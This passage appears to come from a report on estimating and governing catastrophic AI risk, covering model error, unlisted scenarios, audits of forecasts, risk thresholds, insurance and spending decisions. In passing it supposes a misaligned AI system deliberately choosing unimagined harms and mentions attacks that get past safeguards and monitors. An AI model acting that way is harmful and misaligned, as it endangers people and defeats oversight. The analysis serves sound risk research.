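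Ord and colleagues apply the correction to their own argument. In their main example, they raise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong to do so, the estimate should rise to about one in 10 million.

### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues base their estimate of the rate of serious flaws on retractions of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted.

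They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are adequate, and calculation mistakes are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

| What failed | Past example | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
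| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric | A simulation draws the pace of progress twice in the same run |
| Model | The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was about two to four times as powerful as predicted because its designers ignored reactions involving lithium-7 | A fault tree leaves out theft of the AI model |
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew about radioactive heating | Analysts assume that AI systems behave in use as they do in tests |

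Calculation mistakes are the easiest to count. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that 1–2% of doses are wrong, even though staff have good reason to be careful. Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation in a risk assessment. At that rate, a model with 150 calculations, one for each element in the MTAIR software, would have a 14% chance of containing at least one mistake. Most would be harmless, so the analyst should count only those big enough to change the answer.

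Nobody has measured the equivalent rates for AI risk models. Errors of theory are probably the most common, because physicists understood nuclear reactions far better in 1954 than anyone understands advanced AI now. A 1% chance of a serious flaw therefore seems optimistic for any model that covers more than a narrow technical question.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' most detailed case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collision could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that turns ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Before the US collider RHIC opened, physicists estimated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They based this on the survival of stars, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space.

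The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if most planets had been destroyed this way, anyone left to discuss it would be on one of the survivors. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The corrected limit was lower than the original one, so an argument can have a serious flaw and still reach a reassuring conclusion that is right.

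For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, the main worry was black holes. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought a probability that low needed its own argument, and that nobody had supplied one.

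They did praise the collider's safety analysis for using three arguments. The first is that any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. The second is that if they didn't evaporate, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, so the ones that cosmic rays create would have become trapped in the Earth long ago without destroying it. The third is that even if both of those arguments failed, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would show that black holes grow too slowly to matter. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. But they share some physics, and with a β of 0.1, as in the model of safeguards that fail together, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

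### The risk if the model is wrong

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk of disaster given that the argument for safety is flawed. If the argument is flawed, the analyst is left with the estimate she would have made without it, which need not be high.

In some cases the allowance for model error is close to zero. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply doesn't work for AI, because people have described many plausible ways for it to cause a catastrophe.

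An analyst of AI risk can fall back on expert forecasts or reference classes if her model is wrong. Suppose her model puts the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 0.1%, and she thinks the model has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave this outcome 0.73% and the median AI expert gave it 5%. Using the superforecasters' figure as the fallback raises her estimate to 0.23%, and using the experts' raises it to 1.1%. Either way, most of the result comes from the fallback, so she needs to explain that choice as carefully as the model. She should also avoid forecasts by people who relied on the same model.

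The fallback estimate can depend on what went wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance of a calculation error, in which case the risk is 0.1%, and a separate 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case it is 5%. The corrected risk is about 0.52%, nearly all of it from the chance that the theory is wrong. Having a second person check only the arithmetic would hardly reduce this estimate.

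### Scenarios nobody listed

One common flaw is an incomplete list of scenarios. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that, because of this flaw, many current models give only a lower bound on the risk. Analysts can still use a lower bound to find which safeguard would help most, but not to establish that a system is safe. The field has no agreed test for when a list is long enough.

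The simplest way to allow for an incomplete list of scenarios is Kaplan and Garrick's, which gives the unlisted scenarios their own probability, u. If the listed routes have a combined probability of 2% and u is 1%, the total is about 3%. If an analyst's allowance for model error already covers missing scenarios, adding u would count them twice.

Records of smaller incidents can give a rough value for u. In 1953 the mathematician I. J. Good published a rule based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The probability that the next event is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a database has 50 serious AI incidents, and eight of them are the only ones of their kind, there is about a 16% chance that the next will be of a new kind. If unlisted routes also accounted for 16% of catastrophes, a 2% risk from listed routes would imply a risk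 of about 0.4% from unlisted ones.

That condition is doubtful, because catastrophes may have different causes from the incidents in a database, and each new generation of AI can introduce new causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes among its unsolved problems how to identify unprecedented events when incident databases are unrepresentative.

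### Dark speculation

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. To reduce the number of unlisted scenarios, they propose that an organization regularly commission detailed stories about new catastrophes.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government program asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. For AI, one team would write the scenarios and a group of underwriters would estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the two groups apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical of exciting scenarios.

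For observed catastrophes, the frequency is the number of events N divided by the number of years T. If Z̄ is the average loss from those events, and scenario r has an estimated yearly frequency λᵣ and a loss Zᵣ, the expected loss per year is

(N/T) × Z̄ + Σ λᵣZᵣ.

Carpenter and colleagues call this the process-knowable risk estimator. Suppose there have been two AI disasters in ten years, costing an average of $500 million, which comes to $100 million a year. The underwriters then consider three invented scenarios:

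| Scenario | Yearly frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| B | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |

These add $320 million, for a total of $420 million a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still notice some fraction π of the imagined risk. If π is a quarter, her total is $180 million. Carpenter and colleagues call the difference between the two totals, (π − 1) × Σ λᵣZᵣ, her bias.

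But this bias is relative to the speculators' estimate, not to the truth. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and that the other analyst misses things, so it was bound to favour speculation. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are too anxious and find that one exaggerated scenario can push the total past the point where a regulator would ban a technology. Vivid detail adds to this danger because it tends to make a story more convincing while making it less probable. The insurance program doesn't settle whether underwriters can resist this, since it deals mainly with losses rather than probabilities.

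The formulas also treat the scenarios for a given risk inconsistently, adding them in one place and averaging them in another. It makes sense to add scenarios that are different events and to average repeated estimates of the same event. Ten scenarios of $100 million a year each come to $1 billion a year if added and $100 million if averaged.

Several of the method's other assumptions are doubtful for AI:

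- Catastrophes arrive at random and don't make each other more likely. In practice, one successful attack may lead to copies, and a failed power grid may bring down other services.
- Losses have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, a mathematical tool for calculating averages such as the variance. Pareto tails don't have one unless the analyst caps the losses, as Cirillo and Taleb did for wars.
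- People record every scenario and never forget one.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge the first of these problems and raise another. A misaligned AI system might deliberately choose a kind of harm that humans haven't imagined, so publishing the scenarios could help such a system, as well as terrorists. They suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret.

The proposal still seems worth trying, because writing down a scenario can reveal a way to prevent it even if nobody can estimate its probability. But it doesn't supply a value for u, since the estimator leaves out scenarios nobody has thought of. The organization could get some idea of u by tracking how much expected loss each new scenario adds. If the fiftieth adds as much as the fifth, the list is far from complete.

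### Whether such estimates should guide policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these problems are too deep to correct. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past cases, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they regard the resulting numbers as guesses that look more precise than they are.

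Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge tiny probabilities. The Brier score, which measures forecasting accuracy, changes very little when a forecaster gets such probabilities wrong. Suppose that each of a set of events has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 1% overstates the risk a hundredfold, but will on average score only 0.0001 worse than someone who gives the right answer. They conclude that governments shouldn't use such forecasts to justify restricting people's freedom, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk.

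The usual reply is that governments can't avoid acting on some view of the probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worth adopting if the probability of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule because the probability is unknown acts as if the probability were below 0.2%. In *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander made the related argument that a number expresses a belief about a one-off event more clearly than words do.

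In the example, people need to know only whether the probability is above 0.2%, not whether it is 1% or 10%, and rough evidence may be enough for that. But if credible estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, they can't settle the matter, and quoting their mean to two decimal places would hide this. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against a single number for extinction. It is weaker against inputs to a risk model that people can count, such as how often a monitor misses simulated attacks.

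In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) compared ten methods on their rigour, treatment of uncertainty, demands on researchers with few resources and usefulness for policy. They found no single best method. They mainly criticised people who study existential risk for often citing numbers from badly executed versions of a method when better ones are available.

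Seth Baum, who co-wrote the early fault tree for superintelligence, answered in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the easiest methods generally give the worst results. He also argued that only some decisions require the probability. If a cheap measure would reduce the risk and has no serious drawbacks, a government can adopt it without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 10%. The analyst should therefore find out what decision the estimate is for before spending months on it.

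### Checks that remain possible

Engineers can test a flood risk model against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models can't be tested this way, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the models. Workshop participants didn't agree on a standard for validation, but they proposed several partial checks.

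Analysts can test parts of a model with experiments. In the Active Site trial, for example, the median forecast of how many novices would succeed with AI's help proved too high by a factor of five, so a risk model using that forecast would have had the same error in one of its inputs. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing an experiment's results with the model's estimate before putting the results into the model, since the two will agree automatically afterwards.

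Smaller incidents can be evidence against a single model, as well as a reason to change the weights given to several models. Suppose a model predicts two serious incidents a year, and ten happen. If incidents are independent, the model gives ten or more a chance of about 1 in 20,000, so it is almost certainly wrong. But if ten copies of the same AI system make the same mistake, that may count as only one event.

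Analysts can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see how the output changes. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. One way to rank the inputs is by *Shapley values*, which divide a result among them according to how much each adds on average, across every possible order of adding them. A stable ranking shows only that the model is consistent, since a model that leaves out theft will leave it out whichever expert supplies the numbers.

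Every model should also come with a list of its assumptions and the evidence for each. Workshop participants generally wanted analysts to update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only at fixed dates. Analysts need the list to tell which parts of the model such a change affects.

Finally, other people can check the work. Ord and colleagues recommend having them repeat the calculations independently, and also recommend a "red team" that tries to show that the risk is higher than the original team thinks. Jackson and colleagues warn against letting one organization provide services to AI developers and later audit them.

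Independence is hard to achieve. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include sharing the funding, assigning auditors in rotation and giving them a legal right to publish. Auditors also need access to more than an AI system's outputs, because tests of outputs alone miss some risks. Auditing a risk model is much easier than auditing an AI system, provided that the model's authors publish its code and inputs.

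### An audit of the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become far more capable than humans. A separate forecast supported the scenario's dates by estimating when AI would match a company's best programmers while working faster and more cheaply. That estimate was based partly on extrapolating the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

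In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main targets was a growth curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes six months. The total time for any number of further doublings is then

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months at most.

AI would therefore be able to handle tasks of unlimited length within five years, wherever it started. This table shows how long it would take to reach tasks that need about a year of human work:

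| Length of task AI can do now | Each doubling 10% faster | Every doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 41 months | 66 months |
| 1 second | 55 months | 138 months |

With the accelerating curve, replacing today's systems with ones that can barely do anything delays the forecast by little more than a year. Titotal found this insensitivity in the published model and took it as a sign that the choice of curve largely determined the forecast. This is a warning about stability checks, because when an output hardly changes with a seemingly important input, the input may not matter or the model may fail to account for its effect.

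Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly, and found places where the written description didn't match the code. Checking the code against the description can settle the mismatches, but the criticism of the curve concerns the theory, and experts can reasonably disagree about it.

Two of the authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, thanked titotal for the work and accepted several of the criticisms. They defended accelerating growth by arguing that if AI eventually can do any task a human can, however long, there will be no limit on task length, whereas a curve with a constant doubling time only ever reaches finite lengths. This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up at some point, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that 10% is the right rate. They also disagreed with titotal about how to use a rough model. Titotal objected to presenting one as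 rigorous research and basing major life decisions on it, but not to making one. The authors thought that people have to plan around some forecast, and that theirs was still better than most alternatives.

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than its old model had. The group attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The change doesn't prove that titotal was right about the timing, since the critique offered no rival date, and the earlier forecast could still come true even if it was badly supported.

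The audit was done by one outsider without special access, who found problems that the authors and their reviewers had missed. Many models of AI risk treat the pace of progress as a shared driver of the risks, so an analyst who had taken her dates from the original forecast would have carried its flaws into every route to catastrophe at once.

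## Reporting the estimate and deciding with it

A regulator, an insurer and a hospital planner can all use the same risk estimate, but they need different parts of it, and none of them can work from a single percentage. The regulator needs to know whether the risk is above a limit, the insurer needs to know how much money to hold, and the planner needs to know how many casualties to prepare for.

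### What a report should contain

Take the earlier example of terrorists who attempt an attack with an AI model's help and have to get past the safeguards. To complete it, suppose the harm is more than 1,000 deaths before 2031 and the death toll has a Pareto tail with an index of 0.5. A one-page report might look like this:

| Part of the report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Harm and time frame | An AI-assisted terrorist attack kills more than 1,000 people before 2031 |
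| Mean probability | 3.1%, or about 1 in 32 |
| 90% range for the probability | 0.3% to 11% |
| Exceedance curve | More than 1,000 deaths: 3.1%; more than 100,000: 0.31%; more than 10 million: 0.031% |
| Result for each pace of AI progress | Fast: 8%; medium: 2%; slow: 0.5% |
| If fast progress has a weight of 50%, not 25% | The mean rises to 4.6% |
| If the tail index is 1, not 0.5 | The probability of more than 10 million deaths falls to 0.0003% |

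A reader who is sure that progress will be fast can use 8% without rebuilding the model. The last row shows the hospital planner that the figure for 10 million deaths could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Readers shouldn't add a safety margin to the mean just because the range is wide, since the mean already includes the upper end.

The report also needs to list what the mean leaves out. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about a model's inputs, about the model itself, and about risks nobody has analysed. A simulated mean covers the inputs and any alternative models the analyst has built in. She should put her allowance for everything else on a separate line, so readers who disagree with it can change it.

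### Comparing the mean with a limit

When the owner of a US nuclear plant wants to change its approved design or procedures, the owner can calculate how much the change would raise the frequency of damage to the reactor core. The NRC compares the increase with these guidelines:

| Increase in core damage per reactor-year | Response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total risk |
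| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The boundaries are deliberately blurry. Staff review an application more closely as its result nears a boundary, so an owner gains little by lowering an estimate to just below it.

The numbers that the NRC compares with these limits are means, mainly because it developed the limits for that purpose. A mean also rises when the upper end of the range rises, whereas a median need not. In typical reactor studies, according to NRC guidance, the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the distribution, so it is already a fairly cautious figure. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is at the percentile

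Φ(σ/2),

which is the 76th for the pumps described earlier, with σ at 1.40.

AI estimates can have much wider distributions. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal is more than about 220 times the median, the mean is above the 95th percentile. A regulator who switched from the mean to the 95th percentile to be strict would then be applying a weaker test. For example, suppose system A has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. System B has a 99% chance of having a risk of 0.001% and a 1% chance of having a risk of 9.9%. Both have a mean risk of 0.1%. If the limit is 0.05%, both fail on the mean, but system B passes on the 95th percentile, which is 0.001%.

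*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that decision-makers who need a single figure for earthquake risk should always use the mean rather than a percentile. The mean is right for weighing costs against expected losses, but a percentile is better for making a developer collect evidence. If an analyst starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after 1,000 tests without a failure she will estimate a mean failure rate of about 0.1% and a 95% upper bound of about 0.3%. A regulator who applies a 0.1% limit to the upper bound rather than the mean therefore requires about 3,000 such tests instead of 1,000.

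Insurers also use high percentiles, but of the loss rather than its probability. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Capital that covers only an average year's losses is not enough, because a bankrupt insurer can't use later profits to pay its claims.

The NRC also expects owners to show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't change the decision. An alternative counts as reasonable only if engineers broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as good as that of the original assumption. Hardly any assumption about advanced AI is broadly accepted, so a developer that copied this rule could end up testing no alternatives. Testing every assumption that a substantial group of experts holds would be safer.

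### Proposals for numerical limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes limits on the likelihood and severity of harm from AI, like those in other dangerous industries. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. US aviation rules allow at most a 1 in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

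Risk limits in other industries vary so much that copying one wouldn't settle how much risk to accept from AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

The best argument for choosing a limit in advance is that a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable. But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The paper suggests several remedies, including having different people judge separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. This makes the total harder to manipulate, but it brings back the error of treating the steps as independent unless the assessors all assume the same earlier steps and the same state of the common driver. Because estimates are still unreliable, the paper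 recommends that risk limits inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping companies decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards.

A limit also has to specify whose risk it covers. The US used to limit each of three dangers from rocket launches to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Adding separate limits never understates the total risk they allow, however the dangers are correlated. If each AI release is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and six companies each release five models a year, the industry's yearly risk could reach 0.3%. A government that finds this too high should set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies.

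Limits on *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds to some baseline, can fail in a similar way. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, risk can reach 6.7 times its original level after 20 such increases. An absolute limit on the increase helps only if the baseline stays fixed.

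Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to quantify a common limit for cyberattacks. Like SaferAI, they compare the expected damage from attacks with and without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their central assumptions, to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, the developer of a model that can carry out a whole network attack would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion of damage a year.

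They call these figures illustrative. They also acknowledge that the $1 billion used for comparison comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, while their estimate is a yearly total. A model could cause average losses well below $1 billion a year and still carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion attack.

Anterola and colleagues propose triggering stronger safeguards when a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, regardless of the dollar figures. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the earlier models they list had managed it. To avoid acting on one lucky run, they would wait until the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success always puts the bound above zero, so the rule gives no protection against luck.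 A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the safeguards in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50, so they are right to want the number of attempts fixed in advance.

For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

### What the law requires and what developers publish

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, but they may express these estimates as verbal ratings, scores or probability distributions. They also write their own criteria for an acceptable risk, and may base them on an AI model's capabilities. Touzet and colleagues object that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its results. They suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits society has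 set in advance.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions of catastrophe and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a common standard. Promising more in the framework therefore increases a developer's legal risk.

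Most frameworks describe dangerous capabilities in words. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, which identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how probable such harm may be. xAI's 2025 framework sets a numerical limit of 1 in 20 on how often a model may answer certain forbidden requests, but that rate of bad behaviour is compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe.

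Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its models as "very low" in 2026 and later as "low". Readers can tell from this that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. No major developer appears to publish a probability of catastrophe for its own models, although the head of Anthropic has given one for AI as a whole.

Companies may reasonably worry that people will take a rough number too literally, or that it will turn up in a lawsuit. As a compromise, they could use verbal ratings and define each as a range of probabilities. If "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, readers could compare a rating with a limit and add up the ratings of several companies. The scale would need narrow bands at the bottom. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%,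 which would cover both of those ratings.

### Why pooling fails when losses share a cause

Insurance works because an insurer with many customers can predict its total claims much better than any customer can predict their own. But the effective-number formula applies to policies as well as to experts. If any two losses have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below √ρ times that of a single loss, however many policies the insurer sells. The table shows the standard deviation of the average as a percentage of the standard deviation of one policy's loss:

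| Number of policies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 32% |

Even with a correlation of 0.01, an insurer with a million customers is no better off than one with 100 independent customers.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 companies a policy that pays $10 million if an AI agent causes serious damage, and each company has about a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the claims are independent, there will almost certainly be between 60 and 140, totaling around $1 billion. Now suppose every company uses the same AI model. In 199 years out of 200, each company has a 0.5% chance of a claim, but in the remaining year a flaw in the model causes serious damage at all of them. The expected total is still about $1 billion, but the insurer pays about $500 million in most years and owes $100 billion in the bad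 year. It can't get rid of this risk by selling more policies to companies that use the same model.

Policy limits protect an insurer from a single enormous claim, but not from 10,000 claims at once. Without limits, pooling fat-tailed losses can increase risk. If the tail index is below 1, the average of many independent losses is more spread out than a single loss.

Insurers have noticed the problem. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced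 optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Other insurers now insure AI products. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with safety audits. These policies cover ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information. Insurers can pool such losses if they limit how many customers depend on the same model.

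### A government backstop

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to a system with three layers. Each plant's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any costs beyond that.

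Cristian Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that AI developers should have similar arrangements, with clear liability and compulsory insurance. The second layer is attractive because it gives every company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But while most other reactor owners can still pay after a reactor accident, AI companies might not be able to pay after an AI catastrophe, because governments might shut down the industry and investors might abandon it.

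In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure developers against the largest losses and charge each one a fee based on its risk. The government would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The fee would be only as accurate as these estimates, but small errors would matter less than under a strict limit. If a developer's estimated risk rose from 0.099% to 0.101%, its fee would rise by 2%, whereas a limit of 0.1% would force it to stop.

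The usual objection to a backstop, that it makes recklessness cheaper because taxpayers bear the worst losses, is a good argument against a free one. But developers don't bear those losses in full without a backstop either. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so its owners have nothing more to lose once the damage exceeds the company's value. And insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction. At most, a fee for the backstop can make companies pay for the risk in advance.

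### Decisions that depend on the worst cases

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention usually starts with the expected loss, most of which tends to come from the worst cases. For the analyst whose worst scenario was a 0.5% chance of 1 billion deaths, the expected death toll is about 5 million, and more than 99% of it comes from that scenario. Eliminating the 2% chance of 2 million deaths in her estimate would save 40,000 lives on average, while lowering the probability of the worst scenario from 0.5% to 0.49% would save 100,000.

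Nobody can tell a probability of 0.5% from one of 0.49%, or show that a safety measure made this difference. The calculation depends most on the number with the least evidence. It can also favour whoever describes the largest disaster, because a large enough death toll outweighs any small probability. Ignoring the scenario would be worse if 0.5% is roughly right, so the analyst should show how the decision changes when the scenario's probability is ten times higher or lower.

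The economist Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts by comparing AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

Jones then builds a model in which people give up some consumption to lower the probability that AI kills everyone. US agencies typically value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, based partly on the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in a wide range of cases, even if the model gives no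 weight to the lives of future generations. For the United States, 1% of output is about $300 billion a year.

Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,600 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.086 percentage points. The spending would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1% risk, or most of a 0.1% risk.

A simplified version of the calculation also gives the best amount to spend. Let δ be the initial risk, V the $10 million value of preventing a death, and k the spending per person that would cut the risk by 63%. If each further k cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, people should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly a dollar's worth of risk. This happens at

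k × ln(δV/k),

or zero if δV is less than k. The table spreads this over ten years and shows it as a share of yearly output:

| Initial risk | k = $5,000 | k = $20,000 | k = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 9.1% | 27% |

When the risk is 1%, making it four times as expensive to reduce roughly doubles the best amount to spend, but making it twenty times as expensive lowers that amount to zero. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to spend 3.7% of output or nothing. Nobody has good evidence about k, because the world has never spent close to these sums on AI safety, and the field might run out of competent researchers long before it ran out of money.

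V is also open to doubt. A worker who accepts $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death might not accept $1 million for an extra 10% risk. The first choice also doesn't show what people would pay to avoid everyone dying together. The formula becomes unreliable for the largest amounts too, because people who have given up a quarter of their income will value the next dollar more highly. These objections mostly concern the exact figure. They have less effect on Jones's conclusion that the right amount is probably far above current spending, because that conclusion requires only that the first few billion dollars do some good.

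### Choosing without agreed probabilities

When experts can't agree on a probability, a government can look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever of them is right. Ziosi and colleagues describe one such method, Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success, then look for the conditions in which it fails. Ziosi and colleagues say such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI.

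Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A government can allow an AI system's release, require a staged release with extra tests, which costs $50 billion and removes 80% of the risk, or ban the system, which costs $600 billion and removes all of it. The table gives the cost of each option plus its expected damage, in billions of dollars, according to three models of the risk:

| | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% | Largest regret |
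|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Staged release | 52 | 70 | 250 | 42 |
| Ban | 600 | 600 | 600 | 590 |

*Regret* is how much worse an option does than the best one under the same model. The staged release has by far the smallest maximum regret. Its regret is $42 billion under the 0.1% model and zero under the other two, where it is the best option. Someone who gave the three models weights of 90%, 9% and 1% and minimized expected cost would choose the immediate release, which has an expected cost of $28 billion, compared with about $56 billion for the staged release.

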